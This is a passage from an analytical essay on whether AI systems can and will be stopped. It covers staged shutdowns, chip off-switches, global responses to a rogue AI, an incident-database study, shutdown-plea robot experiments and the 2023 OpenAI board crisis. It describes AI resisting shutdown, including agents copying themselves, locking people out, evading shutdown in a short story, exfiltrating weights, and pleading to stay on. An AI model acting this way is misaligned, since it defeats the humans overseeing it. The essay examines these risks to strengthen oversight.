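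A process plant, such as a refinery, is dangerous to stop suddenly because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive chemicals under control. Cutting the power at the wrong moment could cause the explosion or leak that the operators wanted to prevent. Trained staff therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order, and automatic systems move it to a safe state if a measurement passes its limit. In 2017, investigators found malicious software targeting these automatic systems in a Saudi petrochemical plant, but only because the software had accidentally shut the plant down.

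A central system for stopping AI agents could become a target in the same way. Control Room refuses every request when something is wrong, which protects against an agent that tries to disable it. But this also lets anyone who damages Control Room halt all the research that depends on it. OpenAI can probably tolerate that interruption in a laboratory, but a hospital that depended on such a system could not.

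The difficulty in stopping a train is coordination. A passenger who pulls the alarm may know only what is happening in one carriage. The driver has to decide where to halt, and controllers have to hold the trains behind. Stopping one train without telling the others could cause a collision.

Perez argues that agentic AI can combine all these difficulties. An agent may be halfway through a task when it stops, and its work may be spread across several companies that have to coordinate. It may also understand the shutdown mechanism and work around it. Unlike a train, which resists its brakes only through momentum, a capable agent could change its approach once it noticed that someone was trying to stop it.

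### When stopping does harm

Suppose an agent is moving a company's orders from one supplier to another. If it stops after cancelling the old orders but before placing the new ones, the company has no supplier. It might have been safer to let the agent finish or to stop it before it began. Perez notes that a halted agent also leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and that somebody has to close each of these.

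The harm is greater when many organisations depend on the same model. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that essential institutions that share models may fail at the same time. A shutdown would have the same effect. If a thousand hospitals used one model to schedule their staff, switching it off would leave all of them without a schedule at once, including those where it had been working well.

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system "in a safe state". Perez complains that the Act doesn't define this state. A chatbot is safe enough once it is off, but for an agent that balances a power grid, a safe state probably means that human operators or a simpler program have taken over, and that the handover has been rehearsed. Without a replacement, there may be no safe way to stop the agent, even if the switch works well.

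An orderly shutdown takes longer, and it may warn the system. A grid operator would want to tell its customers and bring in extra staff before stopping the agent, and if the agent can read the company's messages, it will learn of the plan too. This hardly matters if the agent merely makes mistakes, but one that might resist could use the preparation time to copy itself or lock people out.

Operators can reduce this problem by shutting the agent down in stages. Perez distinguishes soft stops, which take away an agent's permissions or tools, from hard stops, which revoke its identity and authorisation altogether. An operator could immediately remove the agent's power to create accounts or contact outside machines, leave it the few controls that keep the grid stable, and withdraw those over the following hours. This works only if somebody has separated the permissions beforehand, because an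 operator can't partly stop an agent that does everything through one administrator account.

### Off-switches built into chips

Copies of a model that are outside any operator's control still need chips to run on, so some researchers have proposed building the off-switch into the chips. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed adding mechanisms to advanced AI chips that would enforce rules on their use. For example, a chip might need a licence that its owner would have to renew regularly. James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more detailed design, with thousands of small security circuits in each chip. Each circuit would block the chip's work unless it received a valid, digitally signed licence. The switch would be hard to remove because if an attacker disabled a few circuits, the rest would still block the chip.

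An ordinary shutdown requires somebody to reach each machine. The main attraction of expiring chip licences is that a chip stops by itself when its licence runs out, even if a thief has hidden it. This would deal with stolen and published weights better than anything a developer can do alone.

The length of the licence determines how fast the switch works. If each licence lasted a week, renewal dates were spread evenly, and the issuer stopped renewing today, the average chip would run for another three and a half days and the last one for seven. With one-hour licences, every chip would stop within the hour, but an hour's breakdown at the issuer would also stop every chip that depended on it, including those in hospitals and power companies. It is therefore difficult to make a chip-level switch both fast and tolerant of faults.

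A licence check can establish whether a chip has permission to run, but not which model is running on it. Unless the issuer knew which chips were running the dangerous model, it would also have to stop many chips doing harmless work. Chips already in use have no such circuits, and they could run stolen models for years before wearing out. Whoever issued the licences would gain the power to switch off other people's computers, and foreign buyers might prefer chips from a country that didn't claim this power. The idea seems worth developing for future chips, but it can't stop the systems that exist now.

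### Stopping everything at once

If a dangerous system had spread to unknown computers around the world, people might consider stopping all of them. In 2025, Michael Vermeer of RAND examined three global options for countering a rogue AI: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons, a worldwide internet shutdown, and other AI systems built to find and destroy it. He concluded that existing technical tools might not work against an AI that had spread worldwide.

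A nuclear weapon exploded high above the ground produces a pulse that can damage electronics over a very large area. The pulse would also damage the power grid and so disrupt the water supply, hospitals and food distribution, which could kill a great many people. Governments would need many such explosions to cover the places where AI systems run, and a nuclear-armed country that saw the launches might take them for an attack. Shielded computers with their own generators could survive and keep the AI running.

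Other AI systems could search for copies of the rogue system and delete them, or use up the computing power it needed. This would do much less damage if it worked as planned. But to reach computers whose owners hadn't agreed, these other systems would have to break in and spread, much as the rogue system had. People would then have to be sure that they could switch off the systems they had sent after it.

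Shutting down the internet would stop copies from communicating and spreading, but not from running on machines they had already reached. The internet has no single off switch, because thousands of companies in almost every country operate parts of it, and many of them would have to agree to shut their parts down. Payments, deliveries and emergency services would fail in many places within hours, which would limit how long anyone could keep the network down. Of the three options, this is probably the easiest to undo, but reconnecting the network would also reconnect any copies that people hadn't found.

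## Whether the people in charge would give the order

A control system that can halt a model in 35 seconds works only if someone decides to use it. OpenAI's on-call staff let the test run on after the alert of 27 June, although they apparently had the authority and the means to stop it. The off-switch argument failed there at its second premise, that someone with the power to stop the system will give the order.

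### Newman's obstacles

In the essay on Second Thoughts, Newman expects that the person deciding whether to stop a misbehaving AI system will often work for the company that built it. That person's income and career depend on the system, as do the daily routines of everyone around them. They have long known the reasons for keeping it on, while a reason to stop it will be new and confusing, and therefore easy to discount.

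Stopping the system also angers people. Shareholders, employees and customers each lose something definite and know whom to blame. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, for instance, senior staff were about to receive payouts worth millions of dollars. A shutdown spares everyone on Earth an unknown chance of an unknown disaster, but people are unlikely to thank the operator for that. Newman thinks even an independent board or a government agency would come under pressure to leave the system running.

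The result is delay, because there is always a respectable reason to wait for the next forecast or engineering analysis, and each wait may be sensible on its own. In 2022, NASA left its Artemis I rocket on the launch pad as a storm approached, because moving it indoors would have set back the schedule. The managers kept persuading themselves that the forecast winds were acceptable, and by the time a hurricane was plainly forming, it was too late to move the rocket. It survived and flew later that month, so the managers may have concluded that they were right. Newman expects people to put off a decision about a rogue AI system in the same way, until somebody has to make it in a rush during a crisis.

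### Two disasters and an escalator

On 28 January 1986, NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger despite explicit warnings that the weather was dangerously cold, and all seven people on board died. The warnings called only for a delay until a warmer day, which is about the mildest kind of stop because nothing was running yet. If NASA's leaders wouldn't accept even that, Newman has good grounds for doubting that a company would switch off its main product.

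New Orleans is a better example of putting the decision off. As Hurricane Katrina approached in 2005, Mayor Ray Nagin resisted calls for a mandatory evacuation until the day before the storm arrived. More than 70,000 people were unable to leave, and hundreds died. Evacuating a city takes far longer than ordering it, so each day of waiting reduced what the order could achieve. An earlier order might not have got everyone out, because some people had no car, but it would have given them more time to find one.

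Newman chose both cases because they ended badly. NASA has postponed many launches because of the weather, and officials have evacuated many places ahead of storms that then turned away. The two disasters show that people in charge can reject a well-founded call to stop, but they don't show how often this happens.

For comparison, aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 within days of its second fatal crash, before anyone had established the cause. But the order in which they acted looks a little like Newman's pattern. According to Perez, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and the European regulator did so on 12 March. The regulator in the United States, where Boeing builds the aircraft, was the last of the world's main regulators to ground it, on 13 March.

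The escalator death in Somerville, near Boston, is harder to explain in Newman's terms. The man fell shortly before five in the morning. More than a dozen commuters walked past him, as Braddish reported in *Escalator accident*, and one appeared to watch for a moment before turning away. They had no financial interest in the escalator, would have lost nothing by pressing the stop button, and didn't need anyone's permission to press it.

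Not everyone was indifferent. Two riders pulled at the man briefly before moving on, evidently wanting to help but not thinking of the button. Perez cites research on security footage from several countries in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. Other riders may have taken him for a drunk or assumed that somebody had already called for help, but nobody called for about twenty minutes. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026) reports that the transit authority took more than 22 minutes to make contact with him, even though the station had surveillance cameras.

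In the July accident on the same escalator, the person just ahead of the trapped rider pressed the stop button, according to WHDH's *new video shows escalator injury at davis square t station* (2026). The rider escaped with an injured hand. City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advises people to plan ahead and notice where the buttons are as they approach an escalator. This is sensible because a person who has already thought about the button has much less to work out when somebody falls. Planning ahead would probably also help an engineer on night duty who has never stopped a model before.

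Newman's reasons also don't explain why airline pilots so rarely abandon bad landings. If an aircraft comes in too fast or too high, the rules require the pilots to go around for another attempt. They have the training and authority to do so, and they would be on board for any crash. Yet Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation report which found that only about 3 per cent of these unstable approaches end in a go-around. One likely reason is that nearly all such landings turn out fine, so pilots learn that they can carry on. A company that has ignored a dozen alerts without a disaster could learn the same lesson.

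### When a stop is worth its cost

It would be a mistake to treat every decision to carry on as a failure of nerve. Sometimes the danger is too unlikely, or the shutdown too harmful, for a stop to make sense. A simple rule separates these cases:

stop if *p* × *a* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability of disaster if the system keeps running, *L* is the loss from the disaster, *a* is the share of that loss that a stop would avert, and *C* is the cost of stopping. The left-hand side is the loss that a stop would avert on average.

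Suppose, to use invented figures, that stopping an AI system would cost $600 million, including the disruption to everyone who relies on it. A disaster would do $100 billion of damage, and stopping the system would prevent $80 billion of it. Society should then stop the system once the probability of disaster exceeds 0.75 per cent ($600 million ÷ $80 billion).

Now suppose that the operator bears the whole cost of stopping but only 5 per cent of the loss from a disaster, perhaps because it would go bankrupt before it had compensated the victims. If the disaster was coming, stopping saves the operator only 5 per cent of $80 billion, or $4 billion, so it does better to wait until the probability of disaster reaches 15 per cent. Between 0.75 and 15 per cent, the operator gains by keeping the system on and society loses, even if nobody at the company is reckless or stupid.

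The table shows how the two thresholds move when one of the figures changes.

| Case | Society should stop at | Operator stops at |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.75% | 15% |
| Operator bears half the loss | 0.75% | 1.5% |
| A stop costs $60 million | 0.075% | 1.5% |
| A stop averts only 20% of the loss | 3% | 60% |

Making the operator liable for more of the damage brings its threshold for stopping the system closer to society's, but only up to the amount it can pay. Making a stop less disruptive lowers both thresholds, which is a strong argument for being able to pause one agent or one test without taking down a whole service. Interrupting an internal test causes little disruption compared with withdrawing a product, so a fairly weak suspicion would have been enough to justify stopping OpenAI's test in June.

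The last row shows that delay perversely raises the amount of evidence required by the rule for a stop, because a later stop can avert less of the harm. An operator who waits long enough can therefore be right that a stop is no longer worth it, even though it would have been a week earlier.

Even so, waiting can be the better choice. Suppose the probability of disaster is 2 per cent, and a one-day test would settle whether the danger is real. Stopping at once costs $600 million, plus a 2 per cent chance of the $20 billion of damage that a stop can't avert, or $1 billion on average. An operator that waits for the test pays for a stop only if the danger is real, but the delay may reduce the share of harm the stop averts. If that share falls from 80 to 60 per cent, waiting costs 2 per cent of $40.6 billion (the stop plus the remaining damage), or about $0.8 billion on average, and is the better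 choice. If it falls to 40 per cent, waiting costs about $1.2 billion on average, and stopping at once is better.

So directors who ask for one more day of data may be right, depending on how fast the danger is growing, which they may not know. The calculation also assumes that the system does nothing in response. In Newman's short story at the end of the essay, a board asks its engineers for 24 hours to investigate an agent that has been secretly renting servers. The agent notices that some of its servers have gone down and uses the time to move itself out of the company's reach.

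A bigger weakness of the rule is that nobody can measure *p* for a kind of disaster that has never happened. One competent engineer might put it at 0.5 per cent and another at 5 per cent, which are on opposite sides of society's threshold. When the evidence allows such different estimates, the people in charge are likely to choose the one that lets them carry on.

### Why justified stops look like mistakes

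If an operator stops the system whenever the probability of danger is exactly 0.75 per cent, then on average 397 out of 400 stops would be false alarms and three would catch a real danger. The 400 stops would cost $240 billion in total and avert $240 billion of damage, so 0.75 per cent is the break-even threshold. At any higher probability, the stops would be worth more than they cost. Each stop would be justified by what the operator knew at the time, but each false alarm would look in hindsight like a waste of $600 million.

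If a warning of this strength came once a year, an operator who always acted on it would wait 133 years, on average, to stop a real disaster. An operator who ignored every warning would probably go a whole career without a disaster, and would save a great deal of money. Anyone choosing between the two on their results would mistakenly promote the one who ignored the warnings.

People might not recognise the few stops that did avert a disaster, either. Newman points out that if NASA had delayed the Challenger launch, there would have been no explosion to prove that launching in the cold was dangerous. Newman also thinks a lockdown severe enough to stamp out Covid in early 2020 would have been criticised as excessive. An operator who wants credit for a justified stop would need a record of the evidence they had when they gave the order, because the outcome won't show that they were right.

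False alarms do harm, though, and some of it comes later. If staff and customers stop believing the warnings, they may respond more slowly to the next one. If this halved the share of harm that a stop averts, from 80 to 40 per cent, society's threshold would double to 1.5 per cent. An operator deciding whether to act on a weak warning should count this lost trust as part of the cost of stopping. The lost trust makes a high rate of false alarms less acceptable than the simple rule suggests, but with a loss as large as $100 billion, most justified stops would still be false alarms.

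### What happened in 1,213 incidents

Perez's study of recorded AI harms covers a much broader range of cases than Newman's disasters, though it too consists mostly of things that went wrong. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue maintained by a non-profit organisation, held 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026 when Perez copied it in May 2026. Perez used 80 of them to develop the questions. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then classified the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers, recording what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez settled their disagreements by rules fixed in advance, deciding the hardest cases personally, and removed 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

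In 972 of these, about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. That doesn't mean that people refused to stop it. In 2016, a security robot in a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and went back to its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez records no stop, because the collision was already over. Yet Perez does record a stop for Uber, which suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian. The difference between the two cases is hard to see, and the 80 per cent figure depends on many judgements like these.

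The 241 stops that did occur came from the following sources.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private organisation, such as the developer withdrawing its product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government agency or executive | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting the system off | 34 | 14% |
| An automatic cutoff inside the system | 32 | 13% |

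Newman's claim that no one in control will want to stop the system is too strong as a general rule, because private organisations made 76 of the stops, more than any other single group. Microsoft, for example, took down Tay within a day. But outsiders with legal power made more stops, with agencies and courts together ordering 99. In 2021, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars, and in 2022 a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. Automatic cutoffs, which are what most people picture when they hear "kill switch", accounted for the fewest stops.

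In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, Perez judged that somebody could have stopped the system with means they already had. Together with the 241 stops, that makes 581 cases where a stop was available, and people used it in roughly 41 per cent of them. That figure supports Newman more than the table does, but it probably understates people's willingness to act. A stop that prevents any harm is less likely to reach the database, and in some of the 340 cases people may have failed to notice the problem in time rather than decided not to act.

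In the other 632 incidents, Perez found that a stop was possible in principle, but 506 lacked the legal or institutional authority for it and 126 lacked the technology. Perez attributes the case of COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend, to missing authority. Researchers and journalists documented its errors and racial bias, but no institution had the job of reviewing and suspending it, and it stayed in use for years. One could also say that judges had a stop all along, because they could have ignored the scores. Perez acknowledges that the boundary between an unused stop and a missing one is hard to draw.

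The figure of 506 also depends heavily on how Perez treated deepfakes and other AI-generated content. Perez counted these as legal gaps, reasoning that victims mainly lacked a legal duty on platforms and a remedy that works across borders. Perez also accepts that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance, so another researcher might have counted many of these cases as technical gaps.

The pattern reverses for agentic systems. Perez classed a system as agentic if it pursued a goal over several steps and acted on the world with little supervision, and as assistive if it helped a person make a decision.

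| Kind of system | Incidents | Stopped | Missing authority | Missing technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 883 | 18% | 467 | 71 |
| Assistive | 210 | 23% | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 32% | 5 | 30 |

People stopped agentic systems more often than other kinds, perhaps because autonomous systems make them more wary or because those systems are more dangerous. Perez says it's impossible to tell which from the evidence. The technology to stop a system was missing far more often than the authority, so a new law giving an agency the power to halt agents would achieve little unless somebody also built the means to do it.

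But these numbers are weak evidence about the software agents that companies now use. Of the 30 agentic systems that lacked the technology for a stop, 15 were vehicles, eight were robots, and only six were software agents. Half of the incidents in the database happened in 2024 or earlier. Perez found only two cases of a system resisting a stop: a Cruise robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and the Grok chatbot, which in 2025 kept inserting claims about South Africa into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

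The classification is also uncertain. Before Perez resolved the differences between the two models' answers, they matched in 80 per cent of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60 per cent on whether a stop was feasible. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult cases where the answers had matched, and changed five of them. The broad finding that most recorded harms ended without anyone stopping the system is more reliable than any of the more detailed breakdowns.

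### When the machine asks to stay on

A talking machine can ask people not to switch it off, and psychologists have tested whether people listen. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) had people play the puzzle game Mastermind for eight minutes with the iCat, a small talking robot with a movable face. The robot gave good advice to some players and poor advice to others, and its manner was either agreeable or pushy. The instructions told players that switching the robot off would permanently erase its memory and personality. When the order to switch it off came over a walkie-talkie, the robot begged to stay on, and its speech slowed as the player turned the dial.

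All 38 people whose results Bartneck and colleagues analysed switched the robot off. They took 34.5 seconds on average if it had been both clever and agreeable, and 11.8 seconds if it had been neither. Each group had only eight or eleven people, and the researchers urge great care with the results. Half a minute of hesitation would matter little for an AI system that took days to detect, though it might matter for one that trades shares.

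In a larger experiment, some people never switched the robot off. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) reports results from 85 people, nearly all students. Each spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. A voice from a loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot responded, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was scared.

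Of the 43 people who heard this, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the other 42. Some who left it on said they felt sorry for the robot or didn't want to act against its will. Others said they had been free to choose, were curious about what it would do next, or were afraid of doing something wrong.

The robot's personality made no significant difference to how many participants left it on. Half had met a chatty version that joked and talked about its birthday, and half had met a businesslike one. Among those who switched off an objecting robot, people took longer with the businesslike version, averaging 14.4 seconds against 6.2 for the chatty one. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the emotional plea clashed with the impression people had already formed. If they are right, an unexpected plea from a dull office program might be more unsettling than one from a companion chatbot.

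Nobody left the iCat on, perhaps because its players were instructed to switch it off, whereas Nao's players were only permitted to. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience studies with a robot in place of the human victim. Every participant followed instructions to give the robot the maximum electric shock. The comparison between the iCat and Nao experiments isn't conclusive, because they also used different robots and games. But it suggests that a technician may find it easier to carry out a shutdown order than an executive finds it to give one, since nobody has told the executive what to do.

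Even a machine that doesn't speak can affect the person switching it off. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, asked 40 students to sort screws for about two minutes beside an industrial robot arm that moved as if following their work, and then to switch it off. For half the students, all the motors cut out at once, as they normally do. For the rest, the arm slowly folded in on itself first. Most of the first group interpreted the movement as the arm dying, while most of the second said it had gone to sleep. A manufacturer could use a gentler movement to make switching off a machine less unpleasant, and perhaps make people less reluctant the next time, though the study doesn't show that the students would have refused.

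None of these experiments involved danger, and the participants had no reason to switch the robot off except that somebody had asked or allowed them to. Most people would presumably be less sympathetic to a robot that had hurt someone. But the robots were all simple, and the researchers had written their pleas in advance. A language model can write its own pleas and tailor them to the reader using information it has about them. An operator can avoid much of this by making the decision without talking to the model. OpenAI's Control Room, for example, lets a person mark a job as stopped without any such exchange.

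## The argument that a shutdown holds only with a clear and legitimate reason

People who lose out from an order to stop can still press for its reversal. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired chief executive Sam Altman, then agreed to take him back four days later. Newman's essay treats the episode as a test of whether an unpopular stop can last, although no AI system stopped running. The reader who replied to Newman drew the opposite lesson.

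### From Friday to Tuesday

A non-profit board governed OpenAI, including its for-profit arm, and the independent directors held no shares. The board's duty was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, AI that can outperform people at most kinds of work, benefited all humanity. The board did not run the company day to day, so its main power over Altman was that it could replace him.

Four of the six directors signed Altman's dismissal on 16 November: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley, Helen Toner and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The other two were Altman and the chairman, Greg Brockman. In the announcement OpenAI (2023) posted the next day, the board said Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost his seat on the board and quit.

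Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no warning. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that he couldn't get clear answers from the directors about their decision, and he called the affair "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. On Sunday, Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI staff who wanted to follow them. The same day, the directors replaced Murati with an outsider, Emmett Shear. In a second statement, quoted in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026), they said that Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company, but again gave no example.

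The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that by the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Investors were looking into legal action. Sutskever publicly apologised and signed the letter too. On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left, while D'Angelo stayed.

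### What came out later

The directors' reasons emerged slowly. In December, Toner told the Wall Street Journal that they had wanted to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission", according to Fortune (2023). The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers found that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust between the old board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also found that the old board's first announcement had described its reasons accurately.

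Toner gave examples in an interview that May, reported in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. She said that the board learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT, that Altman had not told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that on several occasions he gave them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said he lied to other directors to get her off the board after she co-wrote a research paper that displeased him. By her account, two executives then told the directors that they could not trust Altman, and sent screenshots to support this.

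More came out through a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused the company of betraying its non-profit purpose. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever confirms under oath that he wrote a 52-page memo for the independent directors, which accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and that he sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner testified at the trial in May 2026 that there had been "no one single cause".

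Altman disputes all this. He spoke of "misunderstandings" and testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The jury did not settle who was right. Musk's claims concerned the company's change of structure rather than Altman's dismissal, and the jury rejected them because Musk had sued too late, as Goldman (2026) explains in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*.

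### Newman and the reader

In the Second Thoughts essay, Newman compares the OpenAI board's firing of Altman to pressing a red button. The button worked, but pressure then forced the board to "unpush" it. Staff were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at a reported $86 billion, and the deal would probably have collapsed without Altman. Newman sets aside whether Altman deserved to lose his job, and reasons that if pressure could overcome a board designed to put its mission ahead of money, it could also overcome a valid order to stop a dangerous AI system.

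The reader replied that Newman had it exactly backwards. For a while, the board had the support of people who presumed that Altman had done something bad, and the world turned against it only when it became clear that there was "no actual reason". Written out as an argument, the reply goes like this:

1. People accept a costly stop when they see a good reason for it.
2. The board gave no good reason.
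3. That is why people forced it to reverse the dismissal.
4. The reversal therefore shows the weakness of one decision, and switching off an AI system would work if there were a good reason to do it.

Newman and the reader both blame the board for failing to give a compelling explanation, but Newman thinks the circumstances made this failure likely. The directors had to wait until they had enough votes, then acted quickly and in secret in case Sutskever changed his mind. People deciding whether to stop a rogue AI system would probably be just as rushed. The reader treats the missing explanation as this board's mistake, which a better-prepared board could avoid.

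The failure of a shutdown that lacked a good reason doesn't show that a good reason would have made it hold, because pressure might have undone it anyway. Suppose Newman expects pressure to undo 80 per cent of costly shutdowns, with or without a good reason, while the reader expects it to undo 80 per cent of those without a good reason and only 20 per cent of those with one. Both expect a shutdown without a good reason to fail 80 per cent of the time, so this failure favours neither view. A shutdown with a good and public reason would distinguish between them. If it held, that would favour the reader's view by four to one, and if it failed, that would favour Newman's by the same margin.

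The reader's argument still works as a defence, because if the board really gave no good reason, Newman can't use its defeat as evidence that a well-founded shutdown would fail.

### What the board lacked

"No actual reason" could mean that the board had no good reason, that it didn't state one, that it couldn't prove one, or that nobody believed it. The remedy is different in each case.

The board probably had a serious reason. The directors' job was to oversee the company, and Toner points out that the chief executive was their main source of information about it. If he was misleading them, they couldn't do that job, however well the company was doing. WilmerHale concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", but conduct can justify a dismissal without requiring one. The reader was therefore too quick to say there was no reason, although hardly anyone outside the company could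 have known of one in November 2023.

A clear reason is specific enough for others to compare with the evidence. The board's stated reason, that Altman was "not consistently candid", was too general for anyone to check. It could have meant anything from a forgotten email to fraud, so people came up with their own theories. A pattern of small incidents is hard to summarize in a sentence, though, and Toner said Altman could always offer an innocuous explanation for any single one.

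Their case was weakest on evidence. Sutskever had spent about a year gathering it, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), but most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati. The memo included a claim about how Altman had handled the safety review of a new model, GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever had not spoken to the colleague whose opinion Altman had supposedly misrepresented, and he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. Asked why he hadn't spoken to the people he named, he answered, "It didn't occur to me," and added that he had since learned the importance of firsthand knowledge.

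Interviewing a dozen colleagues for a fuller inquiry could easily have alerted Altman. Sutskever kept the memo from him because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear, and Toner expected Altman to do everything in his power to undermine the board. Operators who suspect an AI system that can read the company's messages would face the same choice between investigating properly, at the risk of warning the system, and surprising it, which would leave them defending their order with weak evidence.

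Whether people believe a reason also depends on who gives it. Murati had supplied much of the evidence, and as interim chief executive she was well placed to tell the staff so. But she and the board were apparently each waiting for the other to make the dismissal credible. Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in telling the staff. Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, Toner said, and "she didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner also testified that Murati had told the directors she wouldn't serve unless they could "legitimize" the decision. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports Murati's testimony that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted".

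The directors also damaged their own credibility. When executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, Toner replied that this would be consistent with the mission. The staff quoted the remark in their letter, whose text appears in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. A board with a duty to humanity must be willing to sacrifice the company in some circumstances, and Sutskever said he could imagine extreme ones where Toner would be right. But nobody had shown the staff a danger that would justify this, so they took her remark as proof that she was unfit to govern. Sutskever also testified that the directors spent part of that weekend discussing a merger in which a competitor, Anthropic, would take over OpenAI's leadership. The talks ended almost at once over practical obstacles, but they gave people another reason to doubt the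 board's motives.

### Would a better explanation have saved the decision?

The staff letter supports this argument. Its signatories complained that the directors had "never provided any written evidence" despite many requests for specific facts. Nadella made much the same complaint. But people who want a decision reversed for other reasons will also ask for evidence, so these complaints don't prove that evidence would have satisfied the signatories or Nadella.

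Murati and Sutskever are the best test of this argument, because they knew the reasons and changed sides anyway. In the early hours of Monday, Murati texted Altman that the directors had walked her through "all the reasons and the issues with you". Her signature was first on the letter demanding his return. She may never have thought the reasons justified dismissing him, since she described her own concerns as "completely management related". That can't be true of Sutskever, who had wanted Altman gone for at least a year. He said he signed to keep the company from being destroyed.

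The reader's first premise therefore needs qualifying. A good reason makes people more willing to accept a shutdown, but they also ask what it will destroy, and someone fully convinced by the reason can still decide that the loss would be too great.

Toner explained the revolt by saying that staff heard early on that they had only two options, Altman's immediate return or the end of the company. She said some were about to make a lot of money, and others loved their team and didn't want to lose their jobs. Some, she said, were also afraid to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics. Toner has an interest in this account because it puts less of the blame on the board, but it is consistent with what Sutskever said about his own change of mind.

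Microsoft's offer mattered at least as much. Employees who threaten to resign normally risk their salaries, but these employees could expect jobs at Microsoft with their colleagues and their chief executive. Companies often part with their leaders with only a bland statement, and most of those departures stand. The lack of a reason probably undoes a shutdown only if the people who object are also organised and have somewhere else to go.

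It is hard to confirm that the board had public support at first. Field recalls that within a few days, executives and industry leaders spoke up for Altman and hundreds of employees joined an online campaign for his return. If people gave the board the benefit of the doubt, they did so for a weekend at most. Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way, so he had no reason to prepare for the board having so little time. Anyone planning to stop a popular AI system should be ready to publish the evidence with the shutdown order.

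### A sound reason and the right to act on it

WilmerHale considered separately whether the board had the right to dismiss Altman and whether his conduct required it, two questions that the public argument had mixed together. The lawyers found that the board "acted within its broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct did not require dismissal. Someone can also have a sound reason to act but no authority. Suppose a junior engineer sees a model sending its own weights to an unknown server and cuts its connection without permission. The engineer has a very good reason, but the engineer's manager can restore the connection in a minute and discipline the engineer, and the next person to notice something odd will hesitate.

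A legitimate reason has to fall within the authority of whoever gives the order, and they have to act on it through a fair procedure. The chief executive's honesty towards the board was plainly the board's business, but its procedure was much harder to defend. WilmerHale found that the directors acted without advance notice to key stakeholders, without a full inquiry, and without giving Altman a chance to address their concerns. Sutskever called the process rushed and put this down to the board's inexperience.

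Fair procedure matters even when there is a danger to deal with, because it gives people who can't judge the evidence for themselves some reason to trust the result. Murati had seen the evidence and still objected to the process. People with authority may also have less power than they think. The directors were entitled to choose the chief executive, but they couldn't order anybody to keep working for them. Likewise, a regulator with an unquestioned right to stop an AI system would depend on technicians, cloud companies and customers, who could delay the shutdown.

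### How far Altman resembles a machine

Dismissing Altman changed who led OpenAI. It was not meant to interrupt the company's products or avert an immediate danger. This is the biggest limit on what Newman or the reader can conclude from the case, which shows how staff reacted to a dispute about trust. They might have reacted quite differently to evidence that a model was about to hurt people.

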